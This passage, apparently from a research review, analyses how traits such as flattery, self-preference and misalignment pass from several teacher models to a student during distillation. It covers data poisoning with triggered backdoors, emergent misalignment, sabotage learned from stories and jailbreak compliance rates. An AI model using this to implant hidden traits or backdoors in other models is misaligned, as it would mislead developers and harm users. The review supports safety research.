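A Llama teacher that complied with 45 per cent of harmful requests had almost no effect on its student, while a Qwen student changed at every step shown. The Qwen student's response was also nonlinear. Measured against the controls, it took on 32 per cent of its teacher's shift at −0.10 and 61 per cent at −0.25. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists the signal until it is strong enough. Some of the Llama teacher's answers were degenerate at the strongest setting, so the result there is less reliable.

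Qwen2.5-7B responded to weak signals in both studies, whereas the Llama models seemed to respond only to stronger ones. Two studies with different Llama versions can't establish a rule about model families, but they suggest that the same mix of teachers could leave one student unchanged and noticeably alter another.

### Preference leakage

The closest experiment to a real mix of teachers is in *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and the paper tests whether a judge favours students trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a Google model) and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate students on each teacher's answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

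Take teachers A and B. Let a be the percentage of comparisons that A's student wins when A is the judge, and let ā be the average of its win rates under the two judges. Define b and b̄ in the same way for B's student. The preference leakage score is

score = ½ · [ (a − ā)/ā + (b − b̄)/b̄ ].

If each student wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other teacher does, each student's average is 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent. A score of zero means that, on average, the judges do not favour their own students. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7 per cent on one set of questions and 18.4 per cent on another.

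Li and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 answers in which one teacher supplied 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent. The rest came from human writers in one series and from various language models in the other. The score rose roughly in proportion to the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias vanished. Averaging predicts this proportional rise, which also appeared when many models wrote the remaining answers.

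But the students seem to have inherited mostly style. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers, without changing the content, before they were judged. Removing stylistic features such as tone and sentence rhythm cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8. Mathematical questions produced the least bias, and more subjective ones, such as writing, produced more. Finding that style is inherited in proportion to a source's share of the data is only weak evidence about dispositions that rarely show in answers.

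The score also can't detect compounding, because it measures only differences between the judges. A preference that both teachers passed on and both reward equally would cancel out. This may be why GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 together scored close to zero (−0.1 per cent with Mistral-7B and 1.7 per cent with Qwen-2.5-14B). Those two teachers may have similar preferences, or neither may have passed on much that the other rated poorly.

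### Share and count

When a corpus has a fixed size, changing a source's share also changes its number of examples. In Wang and colleagues' corpus of 6,000, a 5 per cent share meant 300 bad examples and a 25 per cent share meant 1,500, so either the share or the number could have determined the result. Separating the two takes two further comparisons. In the first, an experimenter would keep one teacher's answers at 5,000 while raising the others' from 5,000 to 45,000, which cuts that teacher's share from 50 to 10 per cent. In the second, the experimenter would keep the share at 10 per cent and enlarge the whole corpus. Size alone can matter, since hidden preferences grew stronger in Dong and colleagues' experiments as the number of examples rose.

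The Bayesian learner from the discussion of iterated learning suggests that the result depends on a teacher's share of the data when other teachers answer the same kinds of prompt without the trait, and on its number of examples when no other teacher answers them. Suppose the student has a prior worth 100 examples without the trait, and one teacher writes 250 answers that all show it. If the other teachers answer the same kinds of prompt without the trait, the student's estimated rate is 250/2,600, or 9.6 per cent, in a corpus of 2,500 answers, but only 1 per cent in a corpus of 25,000. If no other teacher answers those kinds of prompt, the estimate is 250/350, or 71 per cent, in both.

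In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that nearly the same number of documents can implant a behaviour however large the corpus is. That result probably doesn't extend to broad dispositions such as flattery. The implanted behaviour appeared only after a specific cue, and clean documents don't contradict it because they never contain the cue. Flattery can appear in reply to almost any prompt, so every plain answer from another teacher counts against it. Anthropic also limits the finding to simple behaviours with low stakes.

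*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests a somewhat broader trait. The researchers used a language model to help write short stories in which one person advises another. In some stories, the person being advised turns insulting, and the adviser begins to give subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to produce 6,000 such stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained this sabotage, and then tested it as an ordinary assistant on topics that were not in the stories.

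GPT-4.1 trained with 100 sabotage stories, or 1.7 per cent of the corpus, gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. The control, trained only on harmless stories, gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of conversations. For the open model Kimi-K2.6, the rate with rude users was 5.0 per cent after training on only harmless stories, 18.6 per cent after 100 sabotage stories and 59.9 per cent after 2,000. Twenty times as many sabotage stories produced only about four times the increase over the harmless-story baseline.

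The researchers also ran a stricter test, because some of the assistants' harmful advice might have been an attempt to placate an angry user by abandoning earlier, safer advice. They wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, a user with an eight-month-old son asked whether to put banana or honey in his oatmeal (honey can cause botulism in infants). GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never chose the unsafe option, like the control. After 2,000 stories, it did so in 8.4 to 64.4 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. The same students thus showed an early rise in the previous test but something closer to a threshold in this one.

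The other 5,900 stories were harmless and polite throughout, so none showed an adviser responding well to an insult. Sabotage made up under 2 per cent of the corpus, but it was the only response to an insult that the corpus contained. A second teacher whose advisers stayed helpful when insulted would have made a much better test of dilution.

### Effective weight

A teacher's share of the answers can also be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose two teachers write equal numbers of answers whose average lengths are in the ratio 308 to 188, as in one comparison of two model families. The teacher with the longer answers supplies 308/496, or about 62 per cent, of the text. If the training loss counts every token equally, that teacher's answers also get the same share of the weight in the loss.

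This affects some traits more than others. A formal tone runs through the whole answer, so the wordier teacher gets more chances to teach it. A flattering opening occurs only once per answer, and each teacher still writes half the openings. Some developers instead average the loss within each answer, so every answer counts equally. The opening then makes up a larger share of the loss in a short answer, which gives the terser teacher 62 per cent of the weight on openings. Two developers using the same corpus could therefore favour opposite teachers.

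Examples of equal length can differ in influence too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples vary in how much misalignment they cause, and that data attribution, which estimates the effect of individual training examples on a model, can find the influential ones. Wang and colleagues found that 6,000 examples of bad advice caused more misalignment than 6,000 examples of insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurdly wrong advice. A teacher that supplies a small share of the data could therefore have a large influence if its answers are of a kind that strongly affects the student.

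A teacher's influence also depends on the form of training. The preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6 per cent when students trained on the teachers' text. It averaged 5.2 per cent when students started from human-written examples and then learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers. A teacher that supplies rankings may pass on much less of its manner than one that supplies the same number of answers.

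In *Story Imprinting*, two sources had equal shares of the data but unequal influence. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful, polite characters and 4,000 about a rival type of character. Half the stories of each type contained a trigger, such as one character telling another not to do something. The helpful character would then start talking about bees, and the rival about crows. The researchers also trained students with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn, and averaged the results.

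When the rivals were dismissive and unhelpful, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 per cent of conversations and the rivals' quirk in about 10 per cent. When the rivals were polite but asked for help instead of giving it, the gap narrowed to about 30 per cent for the helpful characters' quirk and 20 per cent for the rivals'. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, because the assistant takes on more from the characters it already resembles.

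Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so a further experiment with GPT-4.1 changed only the name of a university, which the stories mentioned through details such as a branded cup. The assistant adopted the quirks of characters associated with elite universities in 49.6 per cent of conversations, and the quirks of characters associated with other universities in 21.7 per cent. It is unclear why the assistant would resemble a Yale graduate more than a Middle Tennessee State graduate. The researchers suggest that its technical expertise might make it incidentally similar to graduates of elite universities.

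These are characters, not teachers, and the same process generated the competing stories. If the effect carries over to teachers, one whose manner is close to the student's existing persona would outweigh a curt or sarcastic one that supplies as much data. A developer who fine-tunes a polite assistant on equal parts polite and rude teachers might then get a model less rude than the average of the two. Larger corpora could weaken the effect. Simple triggered quirks survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat, but transfer was much weaker when they trained a base model on the rival stories mixed with text resembling its original training data.

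The student had still learned the quirks it showed less often. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it began to favour the dismissive characters' quirk over the helpful characters'. A teacher that seems to have had little influence may therefore have passed on traits that appear only when the student adopts a manner like that teacher's.

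## Answering every prompt together or dividing the prompts among teachers

A teacher that supplies a quarter of a corpus may write a quarter of the answers on every subject, as in per-example mixing, or all the answers on one subject, as in per-corpus mixing. Under per-corpus mixing, the student sees no other teacher's answers on that subject, so it can learn the teacher's habits there at full strength. No published study seems to have measured a disposition under both arrangements. The available evidence comes from corpora that combine datasets with different aims, experiments with marked sources, and methods meant to make students of several teachers more accurate.

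### The same average from two different students

The weights in the ordinary average can depend on the prompt, as Fang and colleagues allow. Write wᵢ(x) for the probability that teacher i answers prompt x. The student's target becomes

m(y | x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · qᵢ(y | x),

and a student with enough capacity and data matches it separately for each prompt.

In the earlier example, teacher A shows a trait 80 per cent of the time and three other teachers each show it 2 per cent of the time. If the developer draws a teacher at random for each prompt, A's weight is 0.25 on every subject. If A answers all the code prompts and nothing else, its weight is 1 on code and 0 on other subjects.

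| Student's trait rate, per cent | Teachers drawn at random | A writes all the code |
|---|---|---|
| Code prompts (a quarter of the corpus) | 21.5 | 80 |
| Other prompts | 21.5 | 2 |
| Average | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Average at temperature 0.5 | 7.0 | 23.6 |

At ordinary temperature, both students show the trait at the same average rate, but the right-hand student would show it in four out of five programming answers. Its measured rate therefore depends on the test prompts. The rate would be 2 per cent in a test of general conversation, which would suggest that mixing had nearly removed the trait, but 41 per cent if half the prompts involved code.

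Lowering the temperature makes the averages differ, because the trait's probability is below one half on every prompt when prompts are assigned to teachers at random, but above one half on code prompts when teacher A writes all the code.

If all four teachers show a trait equally often, the student shows it to the same degree under both arrangements. Relative compounding depends on the teachers answering the same kinds of prompt, because a student whose code examples all came from A will, on code, show A's peculiar traits and the shared ones in their original proportions.

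The averages match only because A shows the trait equally often on every subject. In general, the student's average rate is

Σ [Wᵢr̄ᵢ + Cov(wᵢ, rᵢ)],

where Wᵢ is teacher i's overall mixing share, r̄ᵢ is its average trait rate, and the covariance measures whether it answers more of the prompts on which it shows the trait. Suppose A shows the trait on 95 per cent of code prompts and 75 per cent of others, which still averages 80. Giving it all the code then raises the student's average from 21.5 to 25.25 per cent. A specialist that picked up a habit while training on its own subject would fit this pattern.

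Neither arrangement determines how the student will behave on new kinds of prompt. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the corpus contains no spreadsheets. A student whose code all came from A might treat the request as partly like code. Let v be the degree to which it does so, from 0 to 1. A simple guess for its trait rate is then 80v + 2(1 − v) per cent, which is 41 per cent when v is 0.5. The training loss does not determine v. A student trained with random assignment has no reason to connect the trait with code, but it has not seen any teacher answer a spreadsheet question either, so its rate could still be well above or below 21.5 per cent.

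### Blocks of data with their own habits

A corpus assembled from separate datasets resembles one divided among teachers, since each dataset pairs one kind of prompt with one kind of answer. Murray, Qi and colleagues studied the effects of this pairing in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), using Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 940,000 published examples. They found that the model often learned to associate a dataset's habits with superficial features of that dataset's prompts.

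One mathematics dataset supplied 6.8 per cent of the examples. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appeared in 23 per cent of its prompts but in 0.07 per cent of prompts in the other mathematics datasets. Sixty-five per cent of the first dataset's answers used a Python package for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50 per cent more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the package's output, which was often wrong.

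Formal wording had a similar effect. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the corpus, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded requests with code, even when the request didn't call for any. If a flattering teacher had written that dataset, the student might flatter anyone who writes formally, whatever the subject.

Murray and colleagues also traced Tülu 3's disposition to contradict the user to about 250 examples in the corpus. These correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also denied true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, despite training on hundreds of thousands of examples on other subjects. The mistake became rarer when Murray and colleagues trained models with either fewer of the corrections or added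 questions about real inventions with ordinary answers. Under per-example mixing, other teachers would supply such ordinary answers to similar prompts.

The subjects in a corpus can also limit where a much broader disposition appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on sets of recipes in which every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe, with fish dishes making up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of each set. They asked the models the usual open-ended questions about unrelated topics, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea. With 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who wanted to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user wanted to do so in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7 per cent for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for one bored on a road trip. Both examples come from three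 questions that the researchers singled out, so the rates are not typical.

The recipes contained nothing about money or boredom, so GPT-4o had learned more than to poison fish. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its training loss both by changing its general tendencies and by learning tendencies specific to a context. Safe examples on other subjects counteract the general change but not the context-specific one.

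The misalignment sometimes spread to ordinary questions. The paper's main text reports a rate of zero for these, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving some misaligned answers even with 10 per cent poisonous recipes. None of the corpora contained poisonous recipes for other dishes, so the experiment can't show how GPT-4o would have behaved if the same number had been spread across all the dishes.

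*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that mixing did not completely confine the trait. It compared models trained on harmful financial, medical or sports advice with models trained on the same advice plus unrelated chat. Adding the chat slightly reduced misalignment for some subjects, but the subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

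### Reaching new kinds of prompt

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives some idea of how far a trait can spread beyond the subject it was trained on. It used a toy world of domains and tasks in which a model could behave in either of two ways. After training on one behaviour for a single easy task in a single domain, the model showed that behaviour 15 to 18 per cent of the time in other domains, about 0.3 times the rate in the training domain. For a harder task, the ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the behaviour became more common in the model's earlier training data.

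If 0.3 also applied to the difference between A and the other teachers, A's trait would appear on about 25 per cent of prompts on a new subject (2 + 0.3 × 78). That is close to the 21.5 per cent expected from random assignment, even though the student would show the trait on only 2 per cent of prompts on the other teachers' subjects. This is only an illustration, because the model in the toy world saw no contrary examples during that training.

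A developer may be able to tell which new prompts are more likely to bring out the trait. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that became misaligned after narrow training, more so on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before this training helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also changed the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. In principle, a developer could use such measurements to estimate v for new prompts, though the study did not involve several teachers.

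### Marked sources

Anything that distinguishes one teacher's data, including a label, can serve as a cue. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a label can also change how much a model learns from new data. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements linking the names of famous people to random aliases. Each statement began with a label, which was one of two random strings. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data always agreed with the statements carrying one label and always disagreed with those carrying the other.

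In a second round of training, the model saw new statements, some with each mark, but no questions. Nothing in that round rewarded it for treating the marks differently, yet it later answered questions about the new aliases better when their statements had carried the reliable mark. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It increased with model size, first becoming noticeable at a billion parameters, and with how reliably the mark indicated truth.

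When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on statements with a completely new mark than on those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined both rounds of training, the model did better with the reliable mark. The experiment also concerned facts, which can agree or disagree with other data more plainly than a tone of voice can. If something similar happens with dispositions, a teacher whose answers fit the rest of the corpus could have more influence than its share of the mix suggests.

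A student may not need explicit labels to tell its teachers apart, because teachers often have recognisable styles. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how well models judge sources, points out that training text usually comes without information about its origin, so models must distinguish sources mainly by superficial style.

Labelling each teacher's data with its own system prompt may concentrate an unwanted trait under that prompt, while other prompts can still trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues found this with a related technique. They trained a model on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, and 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters when roleplaying. In nine of ten runs, this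 suppressed the persona when the test had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 per cent. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona out.

The choice of teacher also affects how strongly a trait becomes tied to the system prompt used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, again under a special system prompt, then tested it on other topics under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time when Qwen3-32B had written the false answers and 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on its own text also reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B, so the benefit depends on the student.

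### Merging or choosing the answers

When every teacher answers every prompt, the other teachers have the most chances to dilute one teacher's trait, but the student can become less accurate. *Exploring Knowledge Purification* tested this with TinyLLM, which trains a small student on every teacher's explanation for each multiple-choice question. Accuracy fell as the number of teachers grew, which the paper attributes to conflicts between explanations. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ding and colleagues that also found no steady improvement from adding teachers.

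*Multi-Teacher Distillation*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop talk, gave a reason to combine the teachers into one ensemble before training the student, an approach it calls "ensemble-then-distill". The usual loss tends to spread the student's probability over many outputs, so training on everything the teachers produce may not work well. *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2023) had applied ensemble-then-distill to parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. It combined several parsers' proposed structures into a kind of average tree and trained the student on the result.

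Taking an ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities before training does not change the optimum. Building one consensus answer per prompt works more like a majority vote, so it favours the habits that most teachers share.

*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* compared merging four teachers' explanations with choosing one of them. The teachers were all language models. The figures below are for the largest student, averaged over four sets of questions.

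| Training data | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.18 |
| Correct answers and all four explanations (TinyLLM) | 62.53 |
| Correct answers and one explanation merged by GPT-4 | 63.32 |
| Correct answers and one explanation, chosen by a router that sees only the question | 67.20 |
| Correct answers and one explanation, chosen by a selector trained with the student | 67.55 |

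Choosing one explanation worked much better than merging them. Averaged over groups with different numbers of teachers, merging made students 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than TinyLLM did, while this router made them 2.0 to 3.2 points more accurate. But choosing one teacher per question also divides the prompts among teachers. If the router sends every biomedical question to the biomedical teacher, the student won't see any other teacher's explanations that could counter that teacher's habits on the subject.

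*Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argued for choosing a teacher by question instead of by subject. The researchers trained separate teachers for chemistry, materials science and physics from one base model. The teacher for a question's subject answered correctly 52.9 per cent of the time, but at least one of the three was correct 65.7 per cent of the time. On physics questions, the chemistry teacher was more accurate than the physics teacher.

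Their method uses the teachers only when the student answers incorrectly. Each teacher that answered the question correctly on its own writes a critique of the student's answer. A slowly updated copy of the student receives the critiques, sometimes with a correct answer from another of the student's attempts. The student, which receives neither, learns to match the copy's probabilities. With Qwen3-8B as the student, average accuracy rose from 62.5 to 67.1 per cent, compared with 64.2 when each question went to the teacher for its subject. Using all three teachers without checking their answers lowered it to about 60.6 per cent. The method also helped an OLMo student, but average accuracy fell for two smaller Qwen models and for Llama.

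All these studies measured accuracy, and choosing teachers by correctness doesn't select against a trait. If a teacher flatters as often when right as when wrong, discarding its wrong answers leaves its rate of flattery unchanged. The filter can also increase the trait's share of the data. If teacher A is right 80 per cent of the time and the other three are right 40 per cent of the time, keeping only correct answers raises A's share of the mix from 25 to 40 per cent and the trait's rate from 21.5 to 33.2 per cent. He et al. also reject critiques that reveal the correct answer or fail to mention a concept from the question, but neither check would catch flattery.

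Choosing a teacher separately for each token could cause absolute compounding. In *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026), the teachers are copies of the student given different additional material. Most of the teachers will either raise or lower the probability of a given token, and the method drops any teacher that would do the opposite. It then selects the remaining teacher whose probabilities differ most from the student's. Suppose a student begins an answer with flattery 30 per cent of the time, and four teachers do so 10, 50, 60 and 90 per cent of the time. Three of them would make flattery more likely, so the method would select the teacher at 90 per cent, well above the teachers' average of 52.5. The paper does not test for this effect.

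*DUET* (2026) is unusual in combining teachers that share a behaviour. It trains a model to stop using its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. In one experiment, the teachers were versions of a model that refused in three styles: a plain statement, a polite request and a strict order. Averaging their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, gave worse results than using one teacher. *DUET* suggests that the styles favoured different words and so gave the student no clear target.

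Averaging logits amounts to taking a geometric mean, so the result fits the earlier example of two flattering teachers with different favourite compliments, whose geometric mean contains less flattery than either teacher's output. However, a worse score on an unlearning benchmark does not prove that refusals became rarer.

### One teacher after another

Developers can also train the student on each teacher's data in turn. A simple model shows how much the order could matter. Suppose each stage moves the student halfway from its current trait rate to its teacher's rate, and the student starts at 2 per cent. If A teaches first, followed by the three teachers at 2 per cent, the student ends at 6.9 per cent. If A teaches last, it ends at 41 per cent, although each teacher supplies a quarter of the data in both cases. A trait that all four teachers share would not fade, because every stage reinforces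 it.

Dubiński and colleagues measured how training order affects a disposition, though with two datasets instead of several teachers. After they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, about 0.1 per cent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. With a system prompt that resembled the coding data, the rate was 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. When they mixed the two kinds of data instead, the same prompt produced misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time, even with insecure code making up only a fifth of the corpus.

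The comparison is rough because the experiments varied the data in different ways, but it suggests that the last source can largely override an earlier one, even on prompts unlike those in the last source. A likely reason is that insecure code in a mixed corpus reinforces the trait throughout training, whereas in staged training nothing reinforces it once the chat stage begins. A little of the trait remained on two of the eight questions.

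A student that learns skills from one teacher after another does not always lose what the earlier teachers taught. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a student learned planning from three teachers in turn and forgot severely unless the teachers planned in similar ways. It also describes one in which a Qwen2.5-7B student taught by one teacher at a time scored 65.81 with the best order of teachers, compared with 64.43 when every batch mixed the teachers' subjects. The sequential method in that experiment stored the directions of earlier updates.

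A student may also lose things that its training data never contained. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) trains a student on one fixed dataset with a succession of teachers. The student can pick up a teacher's knowledge of a subject missing from the dataset and then lose it under later teachers, which the paper calls "unseen knowledge forgetting". Hidden traits pass between models in a similar way, so later teachers might erase them too, but the paper covers only knowledge.

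*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its average internal activity for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A student trained on one teacher after another could therefore carry a record of which teacher's material came first. It is unknown whether that record can bring back an early teacher's habits.

### An experiment to compare the arrangements

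A direct comparison would need four teachers trained from the same base model, with one trait that only teacher A has and another that all four share. It would also need copies of the teachers without these traits, to train matched controls. The experimenter could use 10,000 prompts on each of four subjects and have each teacher write 10,000 answers of similar length. One group of students would train on answers from a teacher picked at random for each prompt. A second group would train on answers divided by subject, with each teacher covering one subject and the subjects rotating between runs so that A covered each in turn. A third group would train on the divided answers one subject at a time, in different orders.

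Every student would then answer prompts on all four subjects, prompts on new subjects, and prompts on new subjects worded like A's training prompts. The experimenter would need several answers to each prompt and several students in each group, since results can vary between training runs. If A shows its trait 80 per cent of the time and the other teachers show it 2 per cent of the time, the formula predicts a gap of 78 percentage points between A's subject and the rest when teachers divide the subjects, and no gap when the experimenter assigns prompts to teachers at random. It predicts no difference between those two groups for the shared trait, and makes no prediction for new subjects.

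## Fine-tuning on the ordinary outputs of several model families

A developer who mixes chat models from several companies has to work with whatever dispositions those companies gave the models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained students on the answers of either one such model or four, then tested how the students judged other models' writing and responded to harmful requests. Some results suggest that mixing dilutes a bias specific to one model but not a bias the models share, while others suggest the opposite. The effect of mixing on harmful answers depended on the size of the source models.

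### One source or four

The students were chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B). The prompts came from Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 questions and writing tasks with human-written answers. Schaffelder and Gatt set aside a tenth for testing and had language models answer the rest. In the single-source data, one Llama model answered every prompt. For the multi-source data, they randomly split the prompts equally among four models, so no subject went to only one model.

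| Size of sources | Single source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Falcon3 10B |
| Medium | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Large, Command R+ |
| Large | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

The 8B student trained only on small sources, while separate copies of the 70B student trained on each size of source. Other copies of both students trained on Dolly's human-written answers. All training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

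The single source is always a Llama, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing three quarters of a Llama's answers with answers from other model families. If the source is also the same size as the student, the single-source student learns from its own answers. Schaffelder and Gatt did not train a student on Qwen or GPT-4o alone, so a difference between the single-source and four-source students could come from the mixing or from one of the added models.

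### The students as judges

Each student judged summaries of 100 news articles. Every article had five summaries, one from a human and one from each of the four models in the student's size group. The student compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Schaffelder and Gatt recorded the probability it gave to each choice. A writer's score is its average probability over all its comparisons, so 0.5 means no preference. They calculated two biases:

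self-preference = Llama's score − average score of the other three models

pro-machine bias = average score of all four models − human's score

A preference for Llama's summaries is probably specific to Llama, since Qwen or Gemma would be more likely to favour its own. All four sources could easily share a preference for machine-written text. Both claims are assumptions, because Schaffelder and Gatt did not test the other sources as judges.

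| Student and sources | Self-preference, one source | Self-preference, four sources | Pro-machine bias, one source | Pro-machine bias, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, small | 0.193 | 0.159 | 0.368 | 0.309 |
| 70B, small | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.598 | 0.488 |
| 70B, medium | 0.179 | 0.126 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| 70B, large | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.613 | 0.613 |

Before training, self-preference was 0.258 for the 8B model and 0.238 for the 70B model, and pro-machine bias was 0.558 and 0.620.

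With medium and large sources, mixing seems to dilute only the idiosyncratic bias. Using four sources instead of one lowered self-preference by 30 per cent with medium sources and 18 per cent with large ones, but hardly changed pro-machine bias. This interpretation goes further than Schaffelder and Gatt, who conclude only that multi-source data reduces self-preference slightly more than single-source data.

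The small sources don't fit the idea that mixing teachers dilutes idiosyncratic biases more than shared ones. In the 8B student, mixing lowered both biases by about a sixth. In the 70B student, it lowered the supposedly shared bias by 18 per cent and the idiosyncratic one by only 6 per cent.

Much of the fall in self-preference also occurred without other teachers. When the 8B student trained only on its own answers, its self-preference fell from 0.258 to 0.193, about two thirds of the total fall with four sources. For the 70B student with medium sources, the proportion was just over half. The single-source student is therefore a better baseline than the untrained model, but it is not a matched control because its teacher has the trait.

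### A ceiling on the shared bias

The 70B student's pro-machine score started at 0.620 and cannot exceed 0.625. The five writers' scores must average 0.5, so the models would average 0.625 if a judge gave human summaries no probability at all. The starting score means that the student gave human summaries an average probability of about 0.4 per cent. After training on medium sources, it gave them about 1.0 per cent with one source and 1.4 per cent with four. When a preference is this lopsided, even a large change in its strength hardly moves the score.

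Schaffelder and Gatt also had the students rate each summary separately from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for the bias to grow. The table shows how many points higher, on average, the students rated the models' summaries than the human ones.

| Student and sources | Before training | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, small | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 70B, small | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
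| 70B, medium | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 70B, large | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.44 |

By this measure, mixing medium or large sources strengthened the shared bias. The increase over the untrained model was more than twice as large with four sources as with one. This could be absolute compounding, but confirming it would require the source models' own ratings, since those might favour machine text more strongly than the student's do. Schaffelder and Gatt also found the direct ratings less informative than the comparisons. In the direct ratings, self-preference almost disappeared, and every version of the 70B student rated Qwen's summaries above Llama's.

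### Why the biases might change

None of the training data involved judging summaries, so any effect on these biases had to be indirect. Judges may favour text that they can easily predict, since earlier work cited by Schaffelder and Gatt linked self-preference to low perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens. The 8B model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of the other small models and 7.04 on human answers, so a preference for predictable text could produce both biases.

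However, the changes during training don't support this explanation. After the 8B student trained on its own answers, its average perplexity on human text rose from 8.33 to 11.04, which should have increased its pro-machine bias. Instead, the bias fell from 0.558 to 0.368. This evidence is indirect, because the perplexity figures are for Dolly answers and the bias figures are for news summaries.

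Training may also have made the students worse judges, which would lower their measured bias because random choices favor no writer. The 8B student trained on human answers gave every writer a score between 0.49 and 0.51. Schaffelder and Gatt say this shows that its preferences were eliminated, but it might have become unable to tell the summaries apart. Other tests suggest that its abilities had declined. Another model rated the quality of its replies to harmful requests at 2.79 out of 5, compared with 4.95 for the original model. Adding some deliberately bad summaries would show whether a student had become fairer or just worse at judging.

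### Harmful answers under jailbreak prompts

Schaffelder and Gatt combined 40 harmful requests with 28 jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to trick a model into complying. The original Llama 3.1 70B graded each of the 1,120 responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage that scored at least 4.

| Student and sources | Before training | One source | Four sources | Human answers |
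|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, small | 38.0 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 54.5 |
| 70B, small | 14.1 | 64.1 | 39.6 | 48.4 |
| 70B, medium | 14.1 | 21.9 | 28.8 | 48.4 |
| 70B, large | 14.1 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 48.4 |

All the students gave more harmful answers than the original models. With small sources, mixing limited the damage, but with medium and large sources it added to it. (The paper says that five of the six students trained on human answers or small sources gave such answers more than half the time, but its own table shows four.)

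The quality of a harmful answer also matters, because clear and accurate instructions are more dangerous than garbled ones. The student trained on four large sources gave 57 per cent more answers that scored at least 4 on both harmfulness and quality than the student trained on the large Llama alone. With small sources, the 70B student trained on four gave 45 per cent fewer such answers than the student trained on one.

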